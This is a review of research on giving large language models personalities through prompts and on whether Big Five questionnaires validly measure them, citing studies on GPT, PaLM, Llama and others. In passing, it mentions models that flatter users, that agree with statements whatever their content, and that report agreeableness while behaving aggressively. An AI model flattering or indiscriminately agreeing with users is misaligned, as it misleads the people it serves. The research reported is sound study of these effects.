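# Validity and Realism of Personalities Induced by Prompting in Large Language Models

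## How a prompt gives a model a personality, and what would make it valid

A large language model produces text by predicting what is likely to follow the text it has received, so its apparent personality is easy to change. If the sentence "You are an extraverted person" is placed before a conversation, a chatbot will usually start to sound more sociable. This kind of text is called a personality prompt, and the character it describes, whether through traits, demographic facts or a life history, is called a persona.

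Several groups want such personas to work. Chatbot makers want a manner that suits the job. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an emergency-service bot that ought to be conscientious, and *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds educational tools and mental-health platforms. A trainee teacher who practises on a simulated anxious pupil learns little if no real pupil is anxious in that way. Social scientists have perhaps the most demanding use, since some now substitute personas for human respondents in opinion polls, market research and psychological tests. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) sets out to check this practice.

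All of these uses assume that a model prompted to have a trait behaves, in the ways that matter, like a person who has it. To test that, researchers need a definition of the trait and a way to measure it, and they have mostly borrowed both from personality psychology.

### The Big Five and the scoring of an inventory

The Big Five are five broad traits on which people differ. Openness covers curiosity, imagination and a taste for art. Conscientiousness covers order, self-discipline and reliability, and extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy. Agreeableness covers trust, kindness and cooperation. Neuroticism is a proneness to anxiety, anger and low mood. Each trait is a continuous scale and divides into narrower facets, such as anxiety and impulsiveness within neuroticism. The labels vary slightly. Colby College's page for a recent questionnaire, *The Big Five Inventory–2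 (BFI-2)*, uses "Negative Emotionality" for neuroticism and "Open-Mindedness" for openness. A related model, HEXACO, has six traits.

Psychologists measure the traits with an inventory, a list of short statements that people rate by how well each describes them. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 statements, such as "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet". *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research* reprints it with its scoring key. The IPIP-NEO has 300 statements, and a common short form has 120. A model's answers to an inventory are its self-report.

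The second BFI statement above is a reverse-keyed item: agreeing with it indicates *low* extraversion, so its score has to be flipped. The International Personality Item Pool, or IPIP, a public-domain collection of such statements, gives the rule. For ordinary items "Very Inaccurate" earns 1 point and "Very Accurate" 5. For reverse-keyed items it is the other way round. Here are four extraversion items from its 50-item questionnaire, with answers from an imaginary respondent:

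| Statement | Keying | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | ordinary | Moderately Accurate | 4 |
| Start conversations | ordinary | Very Accurate | 5 |
| Don't talk a lot | reversed | Moderately Inaccurate | 4 |
| Keep in the background | reversed | Very Inaccurate | 5 |

The total is 18 out of 20, an average of 4.5, which indicates a clear extravert. Now suppose someone ticks "Very Accurate" four times without reading. The points are 5, 5, 1 and 1, and the average is 3, the exact middle of the scale. Judged by the average alone, this person would seem ordinarily sociable, but the wide spread of the points reveals the careless answers. IPIP recommends mixing the two kinds of item and scattering each trait's items through the questionnaire, because respondents then pay closer attention to what each statement means. This precaution matters even more with language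 models, because some of them tend to agree with any statement.

### Five kinds of personality prompt

The simplest prompt is a bare instruction, such as "You are an extraverted person". It names only the trait, so the model relies on what it has learned about extraverts for the rest.

A second kind of prompt describes the trait with adjectives. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) assembled 104 adjectives in pairs, such as "silent" and "talkative" for low and high extraversion, and combined them with qualifiers like "a bit" and "extremely" to get nine levels of each trait. A prompt for the highest level of extraversion might read "You are extremely talkative and extremely energetic".

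Behavioural descriptions are statements of what a person does, such as "You are the life of the party". Li and colleagues object that language models do not go to parties, so the sentence carries no information about how an extravert writes. Their second objection, which seems more serious, is that researchers often take the descriptions from the same questionnaires they then use as the test. For example, "Am the life of the party" is the first item in the IPIP questionnaire above. If a model has that sentence in its prompt, its agreement with the item shows only that it can copy.

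Numerical prompts state a score for a trait. In *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, Cho and Cheong (2025) describe high scorers in one sentence and then state the model's score, for instance "Your extraversion score is 80 out of 100". They tested scales with maximums of 10, 25, 50 and 100 on three open models with 8 to 25 billion parameters. In most settings, the models followed the ten-point scale most accurately.

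Finally, a prompt can give the model a biography, which need not mention any trait. Serapio-García and colleagues used 50 short self-descriptions to make one model answer as if it were many different respondents. One description includes the lines "I've never met my father. My mother works at a bank." Biographies can be much longer, and Zhang and Ma's "digital twins" draw on a real person's earlier survey answers. An experimenter who changes one biographical fact may unintentionally change several variables. Zhang and Ma point out that telling a model someone is 65 may also imply retirement, poor health and a certain income.

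### Jiang and colleagues' experiment

Jiang and colleagues carried out one of the first systematic attempts to induce a trait and then check the result. They turned existing inventory items into multiple-choice questions and gave them to the model one at a time. The score for a trait $d$ with $N_d$ items is the average

$$\text{Score}_d=\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{i=1}^{N_d} f(a_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the option the model picks for item $i$ and $f$ turns it into 1 to 5 points, flipping the reverse-keyed ones. They also reported σ, the standard deviation of those points across the items of one trait. The careless respondent above would have a σ of 2. So did BART, a small 2020 model, on openness, with an average of exactly 3.

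The main test compared three prompts on GPT-3.5 (the version called text-davinci-003). The naive prompt was "You are a/an X person". For the second, an automatic search tried out candidate words on a much smaller model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, with a 15-item inventory, and kept the three most effective words per trait. The third was their own method, Personality Prompting or P², which has three steps:

1. Write the naive prompt for the trait.
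2. Replace the trait's name with several descriptive words from psychological studies. (For the low end of a trait, the model supplies antonyms.)
3. Ask the model to write a short description of a person with those qualities, and use that description as the personality prompt.

So P² tells the model to be the extravert that the model itself has just described.

A prompt succeeded if it raised the score on the target trait above the score with no prompt, lowered σ, and human readers recognized the trait. These are the inventory results for three of the traits, with σ in brackets. The last row gives the average score of 619,150 people on the same 120 items.

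| Prompt | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 (1.53) | 3.58 (1.22) | 3.12 (1.69) |
| Naive | 4.58 (1.15) | 4.46 (0.87) | 2.83 (1.62) |
| Searched words | 4.54 (1.00) | 4.50 (0.87) | 2.75 (1.59) |
| P² | 4.58 (0.76) | 5.00 (0.00) | 3.75 (1.42) |
| People | 3.41 (1.03) | 3.66 (1.02) | 2.80 (1.03) |

P² did well by its own standard. It raised all five traits and was the only one of the three prompts to raise neuroticism. The naive prompt, "You are a neurotic person", made the model score less neurotic than it did with no prompt. For extraversion, P² and the naive prompt produced the same average score, and P²'s only advantage was that its scores were more consistent.

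The prompts also changed traits they did not target. The P² prompt for extraversion had its largest effect on neuroticism, which fell by 1.54 points. Conscientiousness and agreeableness rose by 0.71 each, more than the 0.58 rise in extraversion itself. The scores also depended on the prompts' wording. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the P² prompts five times, the induced openness score fell from 4.54 to between 3.67 and 4.25, compared with 3.50 with no prompt, while neuroticism rose in every case.

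For the human test, GPT-3.5 wrote short essays about situations such as waiting alone at a party full of strangers, and 100 people recruited online judged whether each essay showed more or less of a trait than one written without a personality prompt. Half of them judged essays written using P². Of these, 90% recognised the extraverted essay and 92% the introverted one, but only 45% recognised low conscientiousness, which is no better than guessing. There seems to have been only one essay per trait and direction, so each percentage is based on fifty people's opinions of a single text. The extraverted essay was also easy to recognise, since its narrator promises to "use my outgoing personality to make new connections".

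The results did not carry over well to a smaller model. On Alpaca 7B, from 2023, Jiang and colleagues found that the P² prompt for conscientiousness produced a higher extraversion score (4.46) than the prompt for extraversion (4.25). Cho and Cheong later gave Alpaca the 1,000-item version of the test. Alpaca scored lower on all five traits with the naive prompt or the searched words than with no prompt, and P² raised its score only on agreeableness.

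### What validity requires

Psychologists call extraversion a construct, meaning that it can't be measured directly as height can (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). An inventory score is indirect evidence, and construct validity is how well the test measures the trait it is meant to measure. Serapio-García and colleagues applied the standard checks of construct validity to language models, and their study includes examples of failure on most of these checks.

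Reliability is consistency. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) frames it as whether a model gets similar results when the test is repeated, when the prompt is paraphrased or when the random seed changes. Consistency across the items of one test has its own statistic, Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_x^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of item $i$ across respondents and $\sigma_x^2$ the variance of their total scores. If respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others, the totals spread out widely and alpha approaches 1. If the items are unrelated, alpha is 0. PaLM 62B, a base model (one without the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions), had alphas from −0.55 to 0.67. A negative alpha means respondents who scored high on some items tended to score low on others.

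Convergent validity requires two tests of the same trait to agree. For the base model Llama 2 7B, scores on the IPIP-NEO and the BFI had an average correlation of −0.01, so scores on one test did not predict scores on the other.

Discriminant validity requires that tests of *different* traits not agree too much. Tests of the same trait might agree simply because the model gives each persona a generally good or generally bad character. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore required same-trait correlations to exceed different-trait ones by at least 0.40 on average. Flan-PaLM 8B, a small instruction-tuned model, had a fairly high same-trait correlation of 0.69 but a gap of only 0.23.

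Criterion validity is the extent to which test scores relate to things outside the test that the trait should predict. For example, open people tend to be more creative, but openness and creativity were negatively related in PaLM 62B's answers.

Measurement invariance means that a test relates to the underlying trait in the same way in two populations, here people and models. Suppose "Start conversations" is a strong sign of extraversion in people and a weak one in models. Then a person and a model could both average 4.2, but the score would not mean the same thing for both. Zhang and Ma tested first whether the same items group together in people and in their digital twins, and then whether each item is tied to its group with the same strength. They used four recent models, including Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4-Flash. In one of their two datasets, Gemma reproduced the five expected groups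 whatever information it received, but no model passed the second step, and more than half of the items differed significantly. A test can have good reliability and still lack invariance. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found a good alpha alongside a structure quite unlike the human one.

Realism, the last standard, is how closely an induced personality resembles the way real people with that trait speak, vary and act. A simulation that exaggerates a persona's features beyond what real people show is a caricature. The agreeable GPT-3.5 in the table above fails this standard because its average of 5.00 with a σ of zero means it gave the most agreeable possible answer to every item, whereas an ordinary person's answers on one trait vary by about a point. Jiang and colleagues had proposed that human spread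 as the benchmark for a model without a personality prompt, but counted a spread of zero as an improvement once there was one.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Three questions should be kept separate: whether a model has a personality of its own, whether it can imitate a trait stated in a prompt, and whether it can stand in for real people. Jiang and colleagues conflated the first two, because they concluded that instruction-trained models have personalities and then used a paragraph of text to replace those personalities.

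*LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) took up the first question by reviewing earlier studies against six features that psychologists attribute to human traits. Traits are internal, stable over time and consistent across situations; they also distinguish individuals, influence behaviour and describe it usefully. The paper judges that models don't fully meet any of the six, partly because a model's scores change so readily with its prompt. That counts against a model having a personality of its own, but the same sensitivity makes imitation possible, so answering "no" to the first question leaves the second open.

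In one study, models followed stated trait scores well but were poor stand-ins for real people. When Cho and Cheong raised the stated score for a trait from 0 to 90 in steps of ten, the models' inventory scores mostly rose too, with correlations generally above 0.85. They then gave the models the real scores of 17 graduate students and had them fill in the inventory as those students. The typical error was about 1.8 points, compared with their estimate of about 2.0 for random guessing. Zhang and Ma found a similar problem with twins built from far more information about each person. Across 17 decision tasks, the twins averaged between 68% and 72% accuracy depending on the model, yet most correlations with people's answers on individual items were below 0.30. A twin can get many answers right by giving the ones most people give, without capturing how individuals differ.

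The cases that follow are about imitating people and standing in for them, and which of these matters depends on the user. A company that wants a cheerful shopping assistant needs only the imitation, as long as it shows in conversation as well as on a questionnaire. A pollster who replaces respondents with personas needs the personas to differ from one another as people do and their scores to mean what human scores mean.

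## The Google DeepMind and Cambridge validation of questionnaires on 18 models

The strongest evidence that a questionnaire can measure a prompted personality comes from Serapio-García and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind or the University of Cambridge. They released a preprint in 2023, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. PaLM 62B and Llama 2 7B, both base models, failed nearly every check in the study, but many of the other models did well.

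The 18 models date from 2022 to 2024 and belong to the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Six are base models and twelve are instruction-tuned. The best results came from Google's Flan-PaLM 540B, which has 540 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers first checked whether personality questionnaires work on the models. They then tried to set the models' traits with adjectives, and finally had four models write social media posts in character.

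### Turning one model into 1,250 respondents

Reliability and validity are statistics about groups. To find out whether two tests of extraversion agree, a psychologist needs many people, some more extraverted than others. A model that always answers a prompt in the same way supplies one score per test, and nobody can compute a correlation from a single pair of scores. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore created simulated respondents, each a fixed combination of three pieces of text:

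- one of 50 short biographies from PersonaChat, a collection of fictional profiles written by crowdworkers (one includes the lines "I'm allergic to peanuts. I'll one day own a ferret.")
- one of five introductions to a questionnaire statement, such as "Thinking about the statement" or "Regarding the statement"
- one of five wordings of the answer scale, which differ about as much as "rate how much you agree" and "rate your level of agreement"

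That makes 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 respondents per model. Each answered 419 items: the full IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 75 items from other questionnaires. The researchers put each item in a separate prompt, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. Because every respondent took every test, they could pair each respondent's score on one test with its score on another.

The researchers restricted the models to the questionnaires' permitted answers. For the PaLM models, they read the probability of each permitted answer and recorded the most likely one. If a model gives "3" a probability of 0.2, "4" 0.4 and "5" 0.3, the recorded answer is 4, and the fairly high probability of 5 is lost. For the other models, they used software that restricts the output to the permitted options, which produces the same kind of choice. The method is reproducible, and it gets an answer even from a model that would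 otherwise have rambled or refused. Serapio-García and colleagues concede that letting the models generate text might give a more realistic picture of their behaviour.

The sample of 1,250 is closer to 50 people who each took the tests 25 times, because the 25 versions of each biography differ only in phrases that should not matter. The 50 are not all distinct either, since a widow who wants to be a famous photographer and a lover of Italian food named Tom each appear twice with slightly different sentences. Some biographies also state a trait outright, as in "I'm usually very shy" or "People notice how organized I am", so a model can answer some of the questionnaire directly from the prompt.

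The procedure treats each model as a population of characters, whereas *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) treats each model as one individual, which is how most researchers use such tests. A good result therefore means that the scores distinguish the characters one model plays. It doesn't show that the test can measure whether GPT-4o is more agreeable than Llama 2-Chat.

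### How the models scored

Serapio-García and colleagues required three statistics of reliability, one of them Cronbach's alpha, to reach at least 0.70. The average correlation between the IPIP-NEO and BFI scores for the same trait had to reach 0.60, in addition to the gap of 0.40 required for discriminant validity. These are the results for six of the models, with alphas from the IPIP-NEO:

| Model | Alpha, lowest to highest trait | Same-trait correlation | Gap to different-trait correlations |
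|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (base) | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

Instruction tuning made the biggest difference. None of the six base models had a same-trait correlation above 0.05, and Llama 2 was no better at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion. Llama 2-Chat 7B, the smallest tuned model in that family, did much better than the largest base model. Larger tuned models also did better than smaller ones. Flan-PaLM 8B's two neuroticism scores correlated above 0.80, but its two openness scores correlated below 0.40, whereas the largest models did well on all five traits.

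The very high alphas should be read with some caution, because alpha rises with the number of items and the IPIP-NEO has 60 per trait. The choice of statistic also matters. PaLM 62B had its lowest alpha on conscientiousness, but its McDonald's omega for that trait was almost at the maximum of 1.00. Omega estimates how far a single underlying factor accounts for the answers. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the model gave some items the same extreme answer nearly every time, which would lower alpha but not omega.

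GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were reliable and its two tests agreed, but its scores on different traits also correlated at 0.55 on average, ignoring sign. A persona that scored high on extraversion therefore tended to score high or low on other traits as well. The problem was smaller but still present in the best models, where the average correlation was 0.39 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.42 for GPT-4o. In people, the five traits are only weakly related.

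*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* summarises the study as finding high reliability and validity in 8 of the 18 models. That matches the number Serapio-García and colleagues rated better than neutral overall, although one of the eight, Llama 2-Chat 13B, missed their own threshold with a gap of only 0.29. The published abstract is suitably careful, claiming valid measurement for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". The university's publicity was bolder, with St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* announcing the first scientifically validated personality test for chatbots.

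### The eleven outside measures

To test criterion validity, the simulated respondents also completed 11 scales from four other questionnaires. Two scales measured mood, because in people extraversion goes with positive mood and neuroticism with negative mood. Four measured forms of aggression, which agreeable people show less of. Three measured how much a respondent values achievement, conformity and security, which tends to accompany conscientiousness. The last two measured how creative the respondents consider themselves, as a check on openness. A trait passed if its correlations with the relevant scales matched or exceeded those found in people.

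The large tuned models mostly passed this check. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement, 0.73 with conformity and 0.59 with security. In the larger tuned PaLM and Llama 2 models, correlations between openness and the creativity scales ranged from 0.59 to 0.84. Size helped less consistently here than on the other checks. For example, conscientiousness correlated more strongly with valuing achievement in Llama 2-Chat 7B than in the larger Llama 2-Chat models.

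However, all 11 measures are questionnaires, and the same persona fills them in. A psychologist validating a conscientiousness test might check whether high scorers hand in their work on time. Here, the equivalent test was whether a persona that agrees with statements about being organised also agrees with statements about the importance of achievement. Two measures can agree because they share a format, a risk known as common method bias. Serapio-García and colleagues recognised this risk and noted that nobody had first validated the other questionnaires for use on language models.

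The rule that a correlation may exceed the human one creates another difficulty. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave seven families of models, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Big Five answers of 816 Chinese participants. Each model saw one person's 20 answers at a time and had to predict that person's answers on nine other psychological scales. The researchers then compared the correlations between scales in the predictions with those in the real data. For Gemini the relationship was close to a straight line with a slope of 1.42:

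$$r_{\text{model}}\approx 1.42\times r_{\text{human}}$$

Where two traits correlate at 0.30 in people, they would correlate at about 0.43 in Gemini's simulated people. Every model Liu and colleagues tested exaggerated correlations in this way. They suggest that a model answers like an idealised participant, without the random error in real people's answers. Such a model passes by the rule in the DeepMind and Cambridge study, even though simulated people who differ only in the ways theory predicts are not realistic.

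The researchers treated structural validity, or whether the items group into the five expected traits, as secondary. They argued that the standard technique, factor analysis, did not suit their data because the respondents were copies of the same 50 biographies, and that their scoring did not depend on it. They still ran an exploratory factor analysis, in which over 72% of items fell into the expected group for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with under 45% for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The models could therefore still fail stricter tests of the five factors.

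### Setting a trait with adjectives

In the second part of the study, Serapio-García and colleagues changed the personas' traits. They used pairs of adjectives, compiled by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, that mark the low and high ends of each Big Five trait. They matched these to the 30 facets that the IPIP-NEO measures, and a psychometrician wrote extra adjectives for facets that lacked them. This produced 104 adjectives in 52 pairs. For the pair "silent" and "talkative", levels 1 to 4 are "extremely silent", "very silent", "silent" and "a bit silent". Level 5 is "neither silent nor talkative", and levels 6 to 9 go from "a bit talkative" to "extremely talkative" in the same steps.

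A prompt combines a biography with one such phrase for each of several pairs. At level 7 of extraversion, the model has to match a description that begins with a biography such as "I live by a lake. I am a mother." and continues "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous." At level 4, the text after the biography starts "I'm a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent". The questionnaire item and its answer scale come after the description.

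In the single-trait experiment, each prompt set the level of one trait and didn't mention the others. The researchers combined five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies into 2,250 prompts, and gave each of the twelve tuned models the full IPIP-NEO under every prompt. They measured success with the rank correlation between prompted level and test score, which is 1 when a higher level always goes with a higher score. The average correlation was at least 0.80 for eleven of the twelve models. Scores on the untargeted traits changed too, but in Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, a variant trained on more text, they changed much less than scores on the targeted trait. This is better than Jiang and colleagues' result with GPT-3.5, where the extraversion prompt changed neuroticism more than extraversion.

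The difference between scores at the lowest and highest persona levels is more informative than a rank correlation, which reflects only the order of the scores and can be high even when they barely change. Mistral 7B Instruct had a rank correlation of 0.80 for extraversion, but its typical score rose only from 2.32 for an extremely introverted persona to 3.10 for an extremely extraverted one. Both scores are fairly ordinary on a five-point scale.

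In the second experiment, the researchers set all five traits at once, making each extremely low or extremely high. Combining the 2⁵ = 32 possible settings with the 50 biographies produced 1,600 prompts. The table gives the difference between the median scores at the two extremes, averaged over the five traits. The largest possible difference is 4 points.

| Model | One trait at a time | All five at once |
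|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 2.01 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.46 | 0.98 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 3.14 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 2.52 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 3.67 | 2.53 |

Prompts had less control over every model's scores when they set five traits together, and most models lost more than half of their score range. In an extreme case, Llama 2-Chat 13B had a median neuroticism score of 1.70 when the prompt set only neuroticism, at its lowest level. When the prompt also set the other four traits, the score for that same level was 3.79, which is on the neurotic side of the scale. The five-trait experiment is probably the better guide to practical use, since a convincing character needs more than one trait. Even so, GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B kept a range of 2.5 points, so users can still prompt these two to score high or low on a questionnaire.

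### The case that the method is circular

Such a score is harder to interpret because the prompt and the test describe the trait in much the same language. The adjectives for high extraversion include "talkative", and the BFI includes the item "is talkative". Serapio-García and colleagues instead measured the effect of their adjectives with the IPIP-NEO, which they considered the more conservative test because its items describe preferences and situations and do not rely on trait adjectives. This choice removes most of the repeated words, but the meanings still overlap. For high agreeableness, the prompt includes "cooperative" and the test includes "I value cooperation over competition". Some overlap was inevitable because the researchers had matched the adjectives to the IPIP-NEO's facets.

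The circularity argument can be put in four steps:

1. The prompt names the trait in adjectives.
2. The test items express the same trait in other words.
3. Seeing that a statement follows from a description is a task of language comprehension, which large instruction-tuned models do well.
4. The score would therefore follow the prompted level even if the prompt changed nothing else about the model's output.

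If this is right, we learn from a high agreeableness score that the model understood "cooperative", but nothing about how it would treat a rude customer. A human respondent isn't given a list of adjectives to match, so she has to answer from what she remembers of her own behaviour.

Scores became more valid and easier to control with model size and instruction tuning, but reading comprehension also improves with both, so the pattern across models doesn't settle whether the questionnaires measure personality. Serapio-García and colleagues hypothesise that whatever makes a model good at following instructions and understanding language also helps it to emulate traits on tests with related content. A critic could accept this hypothesis and argue that the scores may therefore reflect how well a model understands the questionnaires.

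The first experiment used only biographies, with no trait adjectives, so the argument has to be broader there. A model might infer a rough character from a biography and then give the answers that usually go with it. For the tests to agree, the model would only need to have learned which statements go together, and it could learn that without having a personality. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus predicted the correlations between questionnaire items better than most laypeople and most academic experts did.

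*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from eight open models in the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. The researchers first asked the models which trait each item measures. On the BFI the models were mostly right, averaging 0.83 out of 1 on F1, a measure of accuracy. The researchers then rewrote the items to hide the trait. "Is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers with the original wording, but 24% with the disguised wording, where chance alone would give about 9%. The share fell in all eight models.

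So about half of the apparent structure depended on wording that reveals the trait. The experiment tested the models' default answers, though, not their answers under a personality prompt. The rewording also hid the trait only partly, since the models' F1 for recognising it fell only from 0.85 to 0.68. Indirect items may also be weaker signs of the trait, in which case people's answers might become less consistent too.

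The circularity argument does not imply that the models only match similar words. If they did, a program that measures similarity of meaning should do about as well, but Liu and colleagues tried one and found that the language models reproduced the human pattern of correlations substantially better. They conclude that the models reason about psychology, because the models' written reasoning first turns the 20 answers into a short personality summary and then predicts from the summary. This is evidence against simple word-matching but not against the circularity argument, which requires only that the model can work out what a described person would answer, as a novelist can for a character whose temperament she does not share. The argument leaves open whether the model uses the description for anything besides filling in forms, and testing that requires another kind of output.

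### What the social media posts add

Serapio-García and colleagues took the 2,250 single-trait prompts and replaced the questionnaire with an instruction to write Facebook status updates as the person described. They gave these prompts to the largest model of each family: Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o. The updates had to cover topics such as work, family, romantic life and music. The researchers aimed to collect 225,000 updates from Flan-PaLM and 1.125 million from each of the other models.

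The researchers scored the posts with Apply Magic Sauce, a tool that estimates a writer's Big Five traits from text. Its developers trained it on status updates by real people, from a research dataset that was never public. The tool was a sensible choice because it was not another questionnaire and the models being tested are unlikely to have seen its training data.

The posts followed the prompts closely. Averaged over the five traits, the rank correlation between the prompted level and the tool's estimate ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 across models. The lowest correlation for a single trait was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B, and the highest was 0.89, for agreeableness in GPT-4o. Questionnaire scores and post scores correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

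These results rule out the most dismissive version of the circularity argument, that the adjectives change only which number from 1 to 5 a model chooses. The adjectives also changed what the models wrote, by degrees, and in ways that a tool trained on human writing associates with the intended traits. This is useful evidence for a company that wants its chatbot to sound more cheerful.

The comparison with people is much weaker than it looks. The human figure of 0.38 comes from people who differed naturally. The models' figure comes from prompts that ran from one extreme of a trait to the other, and the same prompt produced both the questionnaire answers and the posts, so the two would correlate even if they had no other connection. For GPT-4o's extraversion, the prompted level had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the questionnaire score and 0.83 with the post score. If the prompt were the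 only link between the two scores, and the relationships were roughly linear, we'd expect them to correlate at about 0.98 × 0.83 = 0.81 across the extraversion prompts. The average of 0.67 pools all the prompts, including those aimed at other traits, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But we should expect a high correlation even if the questionnaire adds no information beyond the prompt. A better test would hold the prompted level fixed and check whether personas with higher questionnaire scores also write more extraverted posts.

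The scoring also relies on vocabulary, which is a problem when models can copy words from the prompt. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) reports that simple programs can identify single traits with 60–80% accuracy from superficial cues in the words, and uses this as an argument for questionnaires. Serapio-García and colleagues had hoped that asking for status updates would discourage the models from copying the prompt's adjectives. Their published samples, the highest-scoring posts, suggest that this only partly worked. A highly open Flan-PaLM persona describes itself as "pretty adventurous and spontaneous", and both adjectives are on the list of 104 used for the prompts. A highly agreeable one calls its mother "the most moral person I know", and "moral" is also on the list. A disagreeable one mostly repeats "I hate people". A word-based scorer could easily place these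 writers correctly, but few real people write like this.

Finally, the instruction for the posts required each update to "reflect the person's character and description", so the models were displaying a trait on request, in a kind of writing that is mostly self-description. Serapio-García warned in the statement from St John's College, Cambridge that a chatbot can report being very agreeable on a questionnaire and still behave aggressively in a task with the same prompts. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) built personas partly with this study's method and compared their questionnaire answers with their flattery of users and their risk-taking, neither of which involves self-description.

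## Whether questionnaires keep their structure and give stable answers

Serapio-García and colleagues gave factor structure little weight, and their method ruled out any effect of question order. Other researchers have focused on both and found less encouraging results.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested the mid-2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat 70B in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They treated each model first as a single respondent without a persona, and then as a population of 100 personas.

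### Agreement bias

As single respondents, the models answered the 50-item IPIP questionnaire, and the researchers compared the results with the answers of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. They were looking for agreement bias, a tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. They defined it as the average score on ordinary items minus the average score on reverse-keyed items, after flipping the latter:

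$$a=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}s(x)-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\bigl(6-s(x)\bigr)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the raw answer from 1 to 5, $T$ is the set of ordinary ("true-keyed") items and $R$ is the set of reverse-keyed items. Suppose a model answers 4 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The first answer counts as 4 and the second as 6 − 4 = 2, so the bias is 2. A talkative person who answers 4 and then 2 scores 4 on both items, so the bias is 0. Answering 5 to every item gives the maximum bias of 4.

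Bias here is how many points higher trait scores are, on average, on ordinary items than on reverse-keyed ones. People averaged close to zero, GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both had about 1.5. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. A bias of 1.5 would be very rare in a person (p < 0.005), and it means a researcher could make the same model look outgoing or reserved by choosing which items to ask.

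Sühr and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback was responsible, since the raters may have preferred models that agreed with them. A larger study makes this less likely. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared them with 20,993 people. People who agree more with "I worry about things" tend to agree less with "I keep my cool". For all the neuroticism items, the correlation between people's average answers to the two kinds of item was −0.82. Across the models it was +0.68, so a model that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other kind too. If trait and bias are independent, the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias is

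$$\pi_b=\frac{1+\rho}{2},$$

where $\rho$ is that correlation. This gives 9% for people and 84% for models. However, some of the models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, whereas training that rewards agreement should push them all in the same direction. The proprietary models had less bias than the open ones, but even Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 had noticeably different profiles on the two kinds of item.

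Both measurements come from models without a persona. Companies train their chatbots to be fairly similar assistants, so the models' traits may differ little, and even a modest bias could account for most of the differences between them. A personality prompt should create larger trait differences and make bias relatively less important, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

### Why the BFI-2 items did not form five groups

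Sühr and colleagues then gave the 60-item BFI-2 to each model with 100 personas to see whether the items would group into the five traits, as they do in people.

Factor analysis finds a small number of dimensions that account for which answers go together. An item's loading on a dimension is roughly the correlation between the two. In human data, the BFI-2 has five dimensions, one per trait. "Is outgoing, sociable" has a high loading on one of them and loadings near zero on the other four. "Tends to be quiet", which is reverse-keyed, has a high negative loading on that same dimension. Each trait has 12 items, so a chart of the human loadings shows five separate blocks of 12, each containing items with positive and negative loadings.

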